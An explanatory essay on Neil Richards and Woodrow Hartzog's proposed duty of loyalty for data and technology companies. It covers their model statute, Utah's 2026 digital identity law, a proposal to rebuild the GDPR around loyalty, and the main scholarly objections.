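# The Duty of Loyalty for Data and AI Proposed by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog

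## What is the duty of loyalty, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The duty of loyalty for data is a proposed legal rule that would bar companies from using people's personal information, or the apps and websites that people depend on, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Trustees, lawyers, guardians and corporate directors already owe duties of loyalty under American law. Law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog want to extend a version of that duty to technology companies.

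*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) sets out the full theory. At the time, Richards was the Koch Distinguished Professor in Law at Washington University in St. Louis and directed its Cordell Institute, through which the two work together. Hartzog was a professor of law and computer science at Northeastern University. Both specialize in privacy, and their proposal begins with a criticism of privacy law.

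### What notice and choice lets through

Most American privacy regulation follows an approach that lawyers call notice and choice. A company discloses what it does with data, usually in a privacy policy, and people get some choice about whether to accept it. In *Confiding in Con Men*, a 2019 article comparing US and European privacy law, Barrett explains that companies outside a few regulated sectors can largely do what they want with data, as long as they don't tell lies that attract the attention of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency.

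Richards and Hartzog think both the notice and the choice are mostly fictional. The notice is a dense legal document that hardly anyone reads, and no one has time to read every notice they come across. The choice is usually whether to use the service at all, and refusing to use email or a phone's operating system is close to opting out of modern life.

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices, but plenty of profitable behavior meets neither standard. To prove deception, the FTC compares a company's conduct with its statements, so a policy that refers vaguely to "improving" or "personalizing" a service is hard to violate. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

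Richards and Hartzog are concerned about three kinds of behavior. One is profiling, where companies sort customers into categories for marketing. They cite shocking examples, such as marketing to rape survivors and to parents whose children have died, but they also object to ordinary categories when companies use them to find out what makes someone easy to sell to.

Another is nudging. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the finding that whoever arranges a set of options, and especially whoever picks the default, has some control over what people choose. Thaler and Sunstein wanted governments and companies to use this power to benefit the person choosing. A company can just as easily use it to benefit itself, by putting a large "I AGREE" button next to a tiny "no thanks", or by requiring extra clicks to cancel a subscription. Designers call these tricks dark patterns.

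In Richards and Hartzog's account, a company can manipulate a person when it knows a great deal about them and also controls every screen they see, because it can learn what works on them and then use it. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has called this "nudging for profit."

This is also why Richards and Hartzog don't expect better consent forms to fix the problem. Notice and choice relies on consent as the main check on companies, but the companies design the screens where people give it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation has stricter requirements for consent and puts real limits on data use, but they think it is inadequate too. It governs personal data, and a dark pattern may not use any. It also allows some processing based on a company's "legitimate interests", which leaves the company to weigh, in private, its own interests against those of its customers.

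Richards and Hartzog draw this diagnosis from other scholars' research and from well-known episodes. They do not estimate how common each practice is or how much it harms people, so the article has no figures to counter the view that most personalization is harmless. Their legal point is stronger. Even when such practices hurt people, notice and choice gives regulators little basis for acting.

### Loyalty is different from care

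The proposed remedy comes from fiduciary law. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or lawyer, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first within their relationship. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), the Yale constitutional scholar Jack Balkin explains that a fiduciary manages something valuable for a beneficiary and owes the beneficiary a duty of care in managing it and a duty of loyalty. The duty of loyalty forbids using it against the beneficiary and usually forbids conflicts of interest and self-dealing, which means using a position of trust for one's own gain at the beneficiary's expense. Barrett explains that such duties exist because people hire fiduciaries to do what they can't easily do themselves, which makes fiduciaries hard to supervise and gives them a reason to take advantage.

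A duty of loyalty differs from a duty of care, though the two are easy to confuse. In a care case, a court looks at whether someone took reasonable steps to avoid causing harm, while in a loyalty case it looks at whose interests they were serving. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver on a longer route to please an advertiser. The road is safe and the software works as its engineers intended, but the driver loses ten minutes. It would be hard to call this negligent. Richards and Hartzog use a detour like this as an example of disloyalty, because the driver shared a location to get somewhere and the company used it for someone else's benefit.

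Some lawmakers have proposed a duty of care for data, and Richards and Hartzog do not oppose one. They think negligence law has been useful for data security, but it depends on provable harm. Victims of identity theft struggle to show which company's data breach led to it. A company that does a very small injury to each of several million customers can argue that each injury is too trivial for a court to consider.

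The Constitution also allows private plaintiffs to sue in federal court only over a concrete injury, which the Supreme Court made harder to show for privacy claims in *Spokeo* and harder still in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). An intangible harm now needs a close relationship to a harm that courts have traditionally recognized. Richards and Hartzog think loyalty has an advantage here because English and American courts have for centuries treated betrayal by a fiduciary as a wrong, whether or not the victim lost money. This argument seems reasonable, but courts may not accept it. A company would surely reply that an app's relationship with its user is little like a trustee's with a beneficiary, and after *TransUnion* Congress probably could not settle the matter just by declaring the two alike.

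### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Others proposed applying fiduciary law to data before Richards and Hartzog did. Ian Kerr suggested it for internet service providers around 2000, and Daniel Solove made a similar suggestion for data brokers and other businesses that collect personal information. Balkin made the idea prominent under the name "information fiduciaries."

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) argues that many online companies are in a similar position to doctors and lawyers. Patients and clients lack the skill to judge a professional's work and have no good way to monitor it, yet the professional encourages them to confide. The law therefore gives doctors and lawyers special duties about what they learn, and in that respect they are information fiduciaries. Balkin says these online companies also encourage people to trust them while keeping their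 operations secret, and their users can neither understand nor check what happens to the information.

Balkin does not think Facebook should owe its users everything a pediatrician owes. His *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (2018) restates the theory and gives three reasons why the duties should be lighter. First, making money from personal data is central to many online services and pays for what users get, which isn't true of medicine. Second, search engines and social networks have an interest in getting people to express themselves in public. Third, people expect a doctor to look out for them and warn them about health risks, but they don't expect such comprehensive care from a search engine. Online companies would still have a core obligation not to act like con artists by winning people's trust to get their information and then working against them.

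The model appeals to Balkin largely because of its implications for free speech law. A company facing privacy regulation can argue that data is information, that information is speech, and that the First Amendment therefore protects its right to collect and sell data. Balkin answers that what passes between a fiduciary and a client is not part of public discourse, so the state may regulate it more freely. For example, a stranger who learns an embarrassing fact about you may have a constitutional right to publish it, but your lawyer generally doesn't. If online companies are fiduciaries, they are in the lawyer's position. Balkin adds that people could then reasonably expect privacy in at least some of what they share with such companies, and police would need a warrant or probable cause to get it.

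Balkin acknowledges that his argument is only as strong as its analogy between modern businesses and the older professions. In his view, deciding which relationships are fiduciary requires a prior judgment about which businesses resemble those professions closely enough, and the First Amendment cannot provide that judgment. The model also does not cover people who have no relationship of trust with whoever built an algorithm, which is usually true of someone whom a lender's algorithm turns down for a mortgage. Balkin uses a different concept for such cases.

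### From trust to loyalty

Richards and Hartzog's idea of loyalty grew out of their work on trust. In *Taking Trust Seriously in Privacy Law* (2016), they argue that privacy law is too pessimistic, focusing on "creepy" practices and harms and expecting too much of people's ability to opt out. They would rather ask which rules make it safe for people to share information. They define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to the actions of others, and argue that it makes possible what they call information relationships, in which personal information changes hands through technology. Drawing on fiduciary law, they propose loyalty as a new basic principle of privacy.

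A year later, in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, Richards and Hartzog listed loyalty alongside honesty about data practices, discretion in using data, and protection of data against outsiders, and described loyalty as the overriding one. The article reviews a book by Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum that recommends obfuscation, for example software that buries a person's real searches among fake ones. Richards and Hartzog see the appeal but call the result second-best privacy because it leaves the weaker party to fend for itself, and they want the law to protect that party instead.

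By 2021, Richards and Hartzog's theory had much in common with Balkin's. Both start from a relationship in which one side has much more knowledge and power, and both borrow from fiduciary law to restrain that side. Richards and Hartzog also maintain that their duty is compatible with free expression. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch counts their trust articles as contributions to the information fiduciary model, which he defines to include any duty on data collectors that fiduciary law has explicitly influenced.

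Balkin's model, however, combines duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Richards and Hartzog concentrate on loyalty, criticize earlier writers (themselves included) for never explaining in detail what it would require, and leave room for loyalty duties less demanding than full fiduciary ones. Their duty also covers the design of digital tools as much as the handling of data, so a dark pattern can breach it even if no personal data is involved.

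Richards and Hartzog also disagree with Balkin about whether a company's size should matter. Balkin wrote in 2014 that a company's status should depend on its services and the trust it invites, and that size alone is not a reason. Richards and Hartzog want obligations roughly proportional to power, with the strictest for companies such as Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook, platforms like Uber, and the large data brokers.

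Richards and Hartzog differ most sharply from Balkin on advertising. Balkin treats these companies' reliance on personal data for income as a reason to ask less of them, while Richards and Hartzog see it as the source of the trouble. Their rule would allow targeted ads only in a transparent and loyal form, and if that means the end of markets in which a platform serves users on one side and advertisers on the other, they write, "so be it." This difference matters when reading Lina Khan and David Pozen's well-known critique of information fiduciaries, which mainly targets Balkin's version.

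### Obedience or best interests

What does it take to be loyal to somebody? American law has two answers, and the 2021 article turns on the choice between them.

Loyalty can mean obeying a person or serving their best interests. A lawyer advises a client but must ultimately follow the client's wishes, even when the client seems to be making a mistake. The trustee of a teenage orphan, however, may spend the trust's money on housing or education rather than sports cars and sneakers, even if the teenager objects. In law, loyalty generally means obedience when the person giving instructions is well informed and can say what they want, and serving their best interests when they are vulnerable or their wishes are hard to determine.

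Defining loyalty as obedience suits privacy law, which has emphasized individual control since the 1970s. It also handles many easy cases. For example, a company is disloyal if a user presses "delete" and it secretly keeps a copy for its own use. But Richards and Hartzog think that few users understand the technology and the legal terms well enough to give the instructions this definition relies on. If loyalty means doing what users say, a company can also design a screen that gets them to say what it wants, which would bring back notice and choice.

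Richards and Hartzog also make a broader argument against relying on people to control their own data. People face too many choices to make them all well, so they give up and accept the defaults. Companies rarely offer the choices that matter most, such as refusing all surveillance-based advertising. Privacy also has value for society, which is lost when each person can bargain away their own.

Richards and Hartzog base the duty on the user's best interests rather than obedience. The practical difference can be small, as their example of deleted email suggests. An obedient company would erase the message at once, while one acting in the user's best interests might hold it briefly in case the user had deleted it by mistake. Under either standard, quietly keeping the message for profit would be a breach.

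Richards and Hartzog admit that this choice is paternalistic. Some people want ads based on surveillance, and a best-interests rule could override that preference. They reply that every duty of loyalty is somewhat paternalistic, because it exists to protect people who are exposed. They add that clashes between what users knowingly want and what is good for them should be rare, since most people never form a specific intention about their data. That is plausible for the details of data processing, but less obviously true of how many hours someone wants to spend on a video app, where people may have a clear preference and a company would have to decide whether to respect it. Richards and Hartzog leave a narrow exception for obedience when following a person's instructions is also in that person's interests, but this does not help when the two conflict.

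### When the duty applies and how it works

In the introduction to the 2021 article, Richards and Hartzog set three conditions for the duty:

- a company invites trust within an information relationship;
- the company has control over the other party's data and online experiences;
- the weaker party exposes their vulnerabilities, trusting that no harm will come of it.

Later in the article they list four conditions, because they separate becoming vulnerable from placing trust, but the substance is the same. They read the first condition broadly, counting padlock icons, privacy settings and policies that open with "your privacy is our top priority" as invitations. They expect most websites and apps to meet the test.

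A duty to serve someone's best interests could take over everything a company does, so Richards and Hartzog limit it to the trusting party's exposure, meaning how vulnerable that person has become to the company through data and online experiences. A dating app would have to look after its users' well-being in the choices they make on the service, the relationships they hope to form and the data it collects. It would have no duty to make sure they brush their teeth or make their car payments, though a wellness app might well remind them about their teeth and a financial planning app about their car payments.

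Within those limits, the duty could serve three purposes. Most directly, it could be a rule of conduct that bars companies from collecting or processing data, or designing tools, in ways that conflict with the trusting party's best interests. A company would have to avoid conflicts between those interests and either its own interests or its duties to others. Richards and Hartzog would also require honest disclosure and would not let people waive the duty by clicking "I agree" to a company's terms of service.

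The duty of loyalty could also work as a rebuttable presumption. American law by default permits any data practice that no rule forbids. Under a presumption of disloyalty, certain practices would be unlawful unless the company could justify them to an independent body or in court. Richards and Hartzog suggest borrowing the "entire fairness" test from corporate law, under which the defendant bears the burden of proof and a judge weighs factors such as the harms and benefits to the trusting party, the company's gain and the imbalance of power between them. They cite the federal health privacy rule under HIPAA as a working precedent. It lets hospitals and insurers use patient data for treatment, payment and running the health system, and requires special, hard-to-obtain consent for anything else.

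Finally, the duty of loyalty is meant to guide the interpretation of other privacy rules, many of which depend on vague terms. For instance, a law may limit a company to the purpose for which it collected data, and the company may then describe that purpose as "personalization." A court applying a duty of loyalty could ask whom the personalization serves. Richards and Hartzog propose as a maxim for doubtful cases that a company should be loyal to the people who trusted it and exposed themselves to it, ahead of its advertising clients. The maxim doesn't determine what those people's best interests are in a given case. For that, they rely on courts to develop narrower rules over time and on legislatures to write some of them into law. Richards and Hartzog later tried to write some themselves in a model statute.

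## What would a loyalty statute require, and has any legislature passed one?

Richards and Hartzog propose a loyalty statute that would combine a broad rule against companies betraying the people who trust them with stricter rules for situations where betrayal is most likely. No legislature appears to have enacted a general law of this kind. Utah has come closest, with a 2026 law whose duty of loyalty covers only digital identity.

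### Two layers

In *Legislating Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards (2022) advised lawmakers to first enact a general duty of loyalty as the primary duty, then add subsidiary duties for five areas where companies have the most opportunity for self-dealing.

The structure comes from older fiduciary law. In *We're so close to getting data loyalty right*, a 2022 article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Hartzog and Richards use lawyers as their example. A lawyer owes every client a general duty of loyalty, but specific rules also forbid mixing a client's money with the firm's, going into business with clients and having sex with them. The specific rules deal with known temptations, and the general duty covers disloyal conduct that nobody foresaw.

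Richards, Hartzog and Jordan Francis, then a legal research fellow at the Cordell Institute, turned this outline into a model act for state legislatures in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (2023). They wanted to show that a loyalty law was politically feasible, so instead of writing their ideal law they started from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a 2022 federal bill that had passed committee with bipartisan support. They rebuilt it around loyalty and copied some provisions word for word.

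Richards and colleagues describe the primary duty as broad and flexible but relatively weak. The subsidiary duties are narrower and stricter, and they take precedence where they apply. The state's attorney general could create new subsidiary duties as technology changes.

### A ban on conflicts

The primary duty bars a company from collecting, processing or transferring personal data, or designing or implementing technology, in a way that conflicts with the best interests of trusting parties. It does not require the company to do good in general, and the company can pursue its own interests unless such a conflict arises.

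A lot depends on what counts as a conflict. Under section 3 of the model act, a practice conflicts with people's best interests when it gives the company a "disproportionate" share of the benefits relative to the risk that trusting parties bear, individually and as a group.

The comparison is between what the company gains from the practice and the risk it creates, which the act defines very broadly. Risk includes physical injury, lost money, damage to reputation, emotional distress, manipulation, discrimination and damaged relationships, a list adapted from work by the privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove. Richards and colleagues add "loss", which covers captured attention and the missed chance to spend the time on other things. Collective risks include damage to public debate and barriers to taking part in civic life. Because the test is about risk, nobody has to show that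 harm has already happened.

Suppose a free weather app uses a phone's location to show the local forecast. There is little to object to, since the user asked for a forecast and the app needs the location to provide it. Now suppose the company also keeps a year of location history and sells it. The company would probably fail the test, because the sale earns it money without improving the user's forecast and lets the buyer work out where the user sleeps.

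Richards and colleagues are particularly suspicious of small favors, such as a coupon or some "personalization", that a company offers in return for data its whole business depends on. They think such a trade might be acceptable in an ordinary commercial relationship but becomes disloyal when people are very vulnerable and carry most of the risk.

Close cases would be difficult, and inconsistent wording makes them harder. Section 3 uses the word "disproportionate," but in their commentary Richards and colleagues write "significantly disproportionate." The extra word could decide a case in which a company takes somewhat more than its share. In a footnote, they instead compare the risks to the trusting party with the benefits to both sides. Under that version, a company could defend a risky practice by pointing to its users' gains, which section 3 does not directly mention.

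The act also doesn't specify how to weigh benefits against risks, such as advertising revenue against a small chance of being stalked, or how lopsided a bargain must be before it is disloyal. Courts would have to decide that case by case. Companies would have to make their own judgments first, because the act requires them to carry out a "data loyalty assessment" every two years, weighing the benefits of their practices against the risks, and to publish a summary.

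### Exposure and the reasonable trusting party

The duty extends only as far as a trusting party's exposure. Under the model act, exposure depends on what the company can see or knows about a person, which options it gives them, and what they can see or know about the company. A company assessing exposure must consider the nature and length of the relationship, the sensitivity of the data, and the choices and signals it controls.

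Richards and colleagues rework the toothbrushing example from the 2021 article using a phone operating system and a dental health app. Google has no duty to remind Android users to brush, since that has nothing to do with running a phone. A dental health app might have that duty, depending on what the company promised and what the app is for. But neither company may sell its users' data to insurers, or to anyone else who might use it against them. Users entrusted their data to both companies, and selling it this way would betray that trust whatever the product is for.

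The toothbrushing half of this example fits a ban on conflicts awkwardly, since a company that sends no reminder has merely failed to help. Perhaps the best explanation is that an app which obtains dental data by promising reminders, then never sends any, has benefited from the data while leaving its users with the risk. Richards and colleagues don't give this explanation, writing only that the obligation "might arise."

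A company with millions of users can't know what is best for each of them, so the act judges its conduct by the interests of a "reasonable trusting party", a hypothetical ordinary person, rather than by each user's individual preferences. The definition is somewhat circular, because a reasonable trusting party is someone whose dealings with companies involve only a reasonable allocation of risks and benefits. A court would need to know which allocations are reasonable before the definition could help much.

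Richards and colleagues also want companies to consider trusting parties' interests collectively. If a practice is good for one group of users and bad for another, they want the company to put the most vulnerable group first, considering characteristics such as race, sex and disability. They put this rule in the proposed legislative findings rather than the text of the act, so it would guide judges without directly binding companies.

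### The five subsidiary duties

The subsidiary duties leave less to judgment. Each contains several rules, of which these are examples:

- Collection: a company may collect, process or transfer data only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate to provide a specific product or service that the person requested, or to pursue a "legitimate interest."
- Personalization: a company may not use data for cross-context behavioral advertising, which targets people according to what they do on other companies' sites and apps.
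- Gatekeeping: before a company passes data to someone else, the recipient must agree by contract to follow the act, and the people whose data it is can enforce that contract themselves.
- Influencing: a company may not undermine people's choices by, for instance, selecting a default setting that puts its own interests in their data ahead of theirs.
- Mediation: a platform on which people interact must let them limit who can contact them and turn off features that prolong use, such as autoplay, with these safeguards at their most protective setting by default. This applies to adults as well as children.

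The collection rule borrows the phrase "legitimate interest" from the GDPR, which is surprising because Richards and Hartzog had criticized that part of European law for letting companies weigh their own interests against their customers' in private. Their version is stricter because an interest is legitimate only if it does not conflict with the best interests of reasonable trusting parties, and the attorney general can list the practices that qualify. But a company would still make the first judgment about its own interests. The ADPPA instead had a fixed list of permitted purposes, which Richards and colleagues thought would soon become obsolete.

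The model act's advertising rules are milder than the 2021 article might suggest. Richards and Hartzog were then prepared to see markets that serve both users and advertisers disappear. The act bans cross-context advertising but allows other targeted ads unless they conflict with people's best interests. It also provides that "first party advertising", such as ads a company runs on its own site using data it collected there, does not violate the duty of loyalty. A large social network could argue that much of its advertising fits this description.

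### Why consent does not excuse disloyalty

Richards and colleagues separate choice from consent. Choice means freely deciding things like which app to use or which settings to turn on. Consent changes the legal relationship between two parties, so that one takes on risks or gives up protections.

Under notice and choice, when someone taps "I agree" to install a map app, the company often treats the tap as permission for everything in its privacy policy. The model act still lets people choose the app, but their consent plays no part in whether a data practice passes the best-interests test. Richards and colleagues compare this to food safety law, under which customers cannot consent to unsafe food.

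Richards and Hartzog argue that this leaves people freer, because no choice people make can authorize a betrayal. That is convincing when the extra data practices were buried in the small print. It's less convincing for someone who understands a trade and would happily give up their browsing history for a discount, because the act would forbid the trade if it were disproportionate, even with their consent.

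### Exemptions, lawsuits and restitution

The act exempts government bodies, contractors that handle data on their behalf, and organizations that Congress has designated to help with cases of missing and exploited children. It also exempts small businesses that average no more than $41 million in annual revenue over three years, handle the data of no more than 200,000 people a year on average, and are not data brokers. The 200,000 limit doesn't count data that a business uses only to take payment and then promptly deletes or de-identifies. The act also excludes employee data, but only because the ADPPA did. Richards and colleagues note that they did not deliberately decide that employees don't deserve loyalty.

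A larger gap is that companies owe the primary duty only to people who have entrusted them with data or online experiences, while data brokers and advertising networks often have no direct relationship with the people they track. The act would require brokers to register, and the contract rule would apply to data that a trusted company hands over. Richards and colleagues accept that fully addressing these third parties would require more rules.

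The attorney general, district attorneys and city lawyers could sue to enforce the act. Two years after it took effect, individuals and groups of people could also sue. A company could not use its terms of service to make people waive their rights or to force future disputes into arbitration.

Successful plaintiffs could recover either compensation for their losses or restitution, which is the money the company gained. Suppose a company earns $2 per person by disloyally selling the data of five million users, none of whom can prove a financial loss. Restitution could come to $10 million even though compensation might come to nothing. Richards and colleagues include restitution because a law that compensated only proven losses would bring back the harm requirement they were trying to remove.

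### What happened to the bills

Several American bills have used the language of loyalty, though Hartzog and Richards think most got it wrong. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced in 2021 and again in 2023, contains a duty of loyalty, but the IAPP article objects that proving a breach requires showing harm. It makes the same objection to Senator Maria Cantwell's Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, which covered deceptive practices and those likely to cause financial, physical or reputational injury or an offensive intrusion on privacy. The driver who lost ten minutes to an advertiser's detour would have trouble proving any of those injuries.

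The ADPPA had the opposite problem. Its first title was called "Duty of Loyalty", and Schatz had lobbied for such a duty, but the title contained no general rule against disloyal conduct. Its main provision would have limited companies to data that was reasonably necessary and proportionate for providing a service or for other permitted purposes. Hartzog and Richards consider this kind of data minimization an important part of loyalty, but it deals only indirectly with manipulation, wrongful discrimination and products designed to keep people hooked. Congress never passed the bill.

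A bill could also include a duty of loyalty under another name. The 2022 version of the Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to act in the best interests of the minors who used them, which is the core of a duty of loyalty, but its drafters called this a duty of care.

Richards and colleagues cite the New York Privacy Act as a state bill centered on loyalty. It was before the state senate in the 2023–24 session but did not become law then. Massachusetts lawmakers also proposed privacy rules built around loyalty.

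In a later article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Serwin, Richards, Hartzog and colleagues write that national privacy regulation looks unlikely soon because of the push for deregulation in Washington.

### Utah's duty of loyalty for digital identity

As of December 2026, no general duty of data loyalty appears to be in force in the United States or the European Union, but Utah has a narrow one. The Utah Legislature's *State-Endorsed Digital Identity Program Amendments* (2026), or S.B. 275, set up a program for digital identity credentials and created a duty of loyalty for anyone processing the information in them. Blockchain Commons (2026), whose founder campaigns for people to control their own digital identities, reported that the bill passed the state senate 25–0 and the house 70–0. It took effect on May 6, 2026, according to the State of Utah's *Utah SB 275* (2026).

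Stanley (2026) analyzed Utah's digital identity law for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Utah Passes Nation's Strongest Digital Identity Bill*. The law's duty of loyalty binds the government agency that issues the credentials, the companies that provide digital wallets for them, and whoever checks them. All must avoid practices that "conflict with the best interests of an individual" or "result in a disproportionate risk" to that person. Stanley thinks the duty appears to stem directly from Richards and Hartzog's 2021 article, along with related work by Balkin and others. The wording supports this, since "disproportionate risk" also resembles the test in the 2023 model act. Utah's law goes further than the model act by binding government, which the model act exempts.

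In most other respects the Utah law is much narrower. It covers only the processing of identity attributes, such as a person's name or age. Byte Back's *Utah SB 275's Digital Identity Bill of Rights* (2026) explains that the law's obligations fall on businesses that choose to accept the state's digital ID and on vendors that update their systems to process it. A social network that never handles a Utah digital ID owes its Utah users no duty of loyalty under this law.

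Individuals cannot sue under the Utah law either, so enforcement depends on state officials. Stanley also doubts that the duty would stop businesses from demanding ID when they don't need it. Businesses must state a purpose and take only the information it requires, but the law does not restrict what that purpose can be. Wallet providers may also sell personal data with the person's express authorization, a kind of consent that the model act was written to exclude.

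Utah therefore has the general rule that the ADPPA lacked, but only some of the specific rules meant to support it. For example, it bans the issuer from tracking where people present their IDs. Stanley would add explicit limits on when businesses may ask for ID and how they may store and share what they learn.

*Data Protection Missed the Point; Loyalty Gets It Right (2026)*, a blog post by a digital identity specialist, praises Utah's law for regulating the relationship between people and institutions rather than just the data, and credits Hartzog and Richards with a similar argument. It proposes a different way to fill in the law's details. People would set out their own terms in machine-readable form, and an institution would accept those terms along with the credential. The terms would define what loyalty means in that interaction. This proposal depends on people knowing what to ask for,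 which brings it close to the loyalty as obedience that Richards and Hartzog rejected.

### A proposal for Europe

In Europe, the idea has become a policy proposal. Czarnocki (2025), in *Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act*, a brief for the Martens Centre think tank, recommends rebuilding the GDPR around a duty of loyalty. Anyone who processes personal data would have to act in the best interests of the people the processing may affect, with heavier obligations where the risk is greater. Companies with little power over people's data would face lighter regulation than they do now.

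This duty would reach further than the American model. Czarnocki would extend it to people who merely appear in the same database or fit the same profile as someone else, whether or not they ever trusted the company. That would cover many of the data brokers that the model act's primary duty misses, but it gives up the relationship of trust on which Richards and Hartzog base their case for loyalty. Czarnocki pairs the duty with substantial deregulation, including repeal of the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, arguing that a reformed GDPR would cover the gravest risks.

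## Do the objections defeat the proposal?

Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known critique of fiduciary duties for technology companies, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, in 2019. They agree with Balkin that dominant platforms do harm that calls for regulation, but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right way to regulate them.

The objections were made against Balkin, and some apply only to his proposal. In 2016, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed a "grand bargain" in which companies could choose to become information fiduciaries and would in return escape many state privacy laws. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Pozen called this a raw deal, because states have done important work enforcing privacy. Richards and Hartzog offer no such exchange. Their model act is itself a state law, and companies could not opt out of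 it.

In their introduction to an online *Symposium* on the article, Khan and Pozen also criticize the comparison with doctors and lawyers. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook could connect friends without tracking them across the internet. Patients also understand the basic terms of the relationship, whereas surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know it collects data to classify their interests and traits.

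This objection is a bigger problem for Balkin than for Richards and Hartzog, who base their duty on exposure and unequal power rather than professional expertise. Users' ignorance even supports their case, because it is one of their reasons for preferring a duty to serve users' best interests over a duty to obey them. Other objections apply to both versions, and Hartzog and Richards (2022) try to answer them in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*.

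### Directors and shareholders

Khan and Pozen argue that Facebook makes money from addictive use, inflammatory posts and weak privacy. Directors who put users first would change these practices and reduce profits. But most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must treat shareholders' welfare as their goal. They conclude that unless legislators rewrote corporate law, the duty to users would shrink until it no longer threatened the company's value.

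Tuch replies that they have confused the directors with the company. Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, while an information fiduciary law would impose duties on the company itself. BlackRock, for example, often acts as a fiduciary for the customers whose money it manages, even though its directors owe loyalty to its shareholders. Directors still decide what the company does, but Delaware law requires them to keep it within the law even when breaking the law would be profitable. Richards and Hartzog compare their duty to the minimum wage, which also costs shareholders money without putting directors in breach of their duties.

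Courts also rarely punish directors for failing to maximize profit. Tuch reports that the only known example outside corporate takeovers is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), in which Henry Ford testified that his company existed to do good and "incidentally to make money."

Tuch's reply seems right, and Balkin also rejects the supposed conflict. Khan and Pozen reported that Balkin had come to assume that directors' duties would need to be limited, but in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he describes his model as "fully consistent" with those duties.

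The remaining worry is about incentives. Pozen told Fitch that shareholders' interests would keep prevailing unless a reform left directors no legal choice. A mandatory loyalty law removes that choice where its requirements are clear, but directors will be tempted to read unclear requirements in shareholders' favor.

### A duty owed to the company

Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, answer the shareholder objection by arguing that Delaware law already contains a kind of data loyalty. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks and must not knowingly ignore warning signs. Serwin and colleagues argue that most companies now depend on personal data, so this duty covers data breaches, lawsuits over data and even foreseeable changes in privacy law.

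No Delaware court has directly recognized such a duty. Shareholders sued directors after data breaches at Marriott and SolarWinds, and the courts dismissed both cases. Marriott's board had known that its data protection was inadequate, but it had tried to fix the problem, which was enough to defeat a claim of bad faith. But the judges wrote that cybersecurity deserves a board's attention, and Serwin and colleagues take this as a sign that a stronger case could succeed.

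Directors' duty of loyalty would protect users only indirectly. Serwin and colleagues acknowledge that directors owe this duty to the company, not to the people whose data it holds. If a company sells its users' location histories lawfully and at a profit, with little risk to itself, its directors have probably not breached that duty.

One of their own examples shows how far the two duties can diverge. In 2021, Apple began requiring apps to get users' permission before tracking them across other apps, and Meta told investors that this would cut its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. Apple's change protected users, but for Meta's directors it was a business risk.

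The corporate duty would be more useful alongside a loyalty statute, because directors would then have to treat violations of the statute as a risk to the company. On its own, the duty mostly helps in arguments with legislators. Serwin and colleagues point out that companies can hardly call loyalty radical or unworkable when their own directors have long owed it.

### Would loyalty protect the largest platforms?

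Khan and Pozen's deeper complaint is about Facebook's power. They blame many of the harms on its business model and market dominance, and worry that a loyalty duty would change neither while making the company look trustworthy. Legislators might then lose interest in stronger measures. Pozen found it suspicious that Mark Zuckerberg had shown interest in the idea of such a duty.

He and Khan would rather treat large platforms as infrastructure, for example by banning discrimination between customers or limiting which lines of business a platform can enter. They also compare data collection to pollution, which a government could tax.

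Balkin replied in 2020 that reformers need both approaches, and that antitrust alone could make some privacy problems worse. Richards and Hartzog also reject the choice between them, writing that even loyal companies might need to be broken up and that small companies can be disloyal. Tuch adds that if strict duties forced fundamental changes on these companies, Khan and Pozen would have a reason to support those duties.

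A government could impose a duty of loyalty and still break up a company. Pozen accepts that the two could be combined in theory, so the disagreement is about whether a loyalty duty would draw political attention away from breakups. That is hard to test because no general loyalty law has passed. But merely proposing one evidently didn't stop the federal government from bringing antitrust cases against Google, Facebook and Amazon, since it did so while loyalty bills were before Congress. The Amazon case was brought under Khan herself.

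The model act could entrench large platforms more directly, because it bans cross-context ads but protects first-party ones. Google and Meta have enormous amounts of their own data. A small news site has little and may depend on an advertising network that tracks people elsewhere. The act might exempt the news site as a small business, but probably not the network. Richards and Hartzog could fix this by narrowing the protection for first-party ads, which would also bring the act closer to their original view of advertising.

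### Collective harm and conflicts between users

Another objection is that a duty of loyalty treats a collective problem as a series of relationships between one person and one company. Viljoen provides the theory behind this objection in *Democratic Data* (2021), arguing that companies collect data mainly to find population patterns that they can then apply to anyone who fits them.

Suppose a fitness app company discovers that certain sleep habits predict depression and sells this finding to insurers. An insurer could use it against people who have never installed the app. Letting the app's users delete their data, or paying them for it, would not help those people.

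Viljoen directs her criticism at individual control over data and payment for it, rather than at fiduciary duties. A duty of loyalty avoids part of this criticism because it restricts what companies do instead of relying on individuals to exercise rights. Hartzog and Richards also want the duty to protect groups with the same vulnerabilities. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty*, a summary of their 2022 article, explains that lawmakers would define best interests to include the collective good. The model act accordingly counts damage to public debate as a risk.

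A practice may help some users and hurt others. The model act's "reasonable trusting party" works well enough as a guide when users merely have different tastes, but it is less helpful when their interests are opposed. For example, a feature that shows who is nearby could help someone new in town make friends, but it could also help an abusive man find his former partner.

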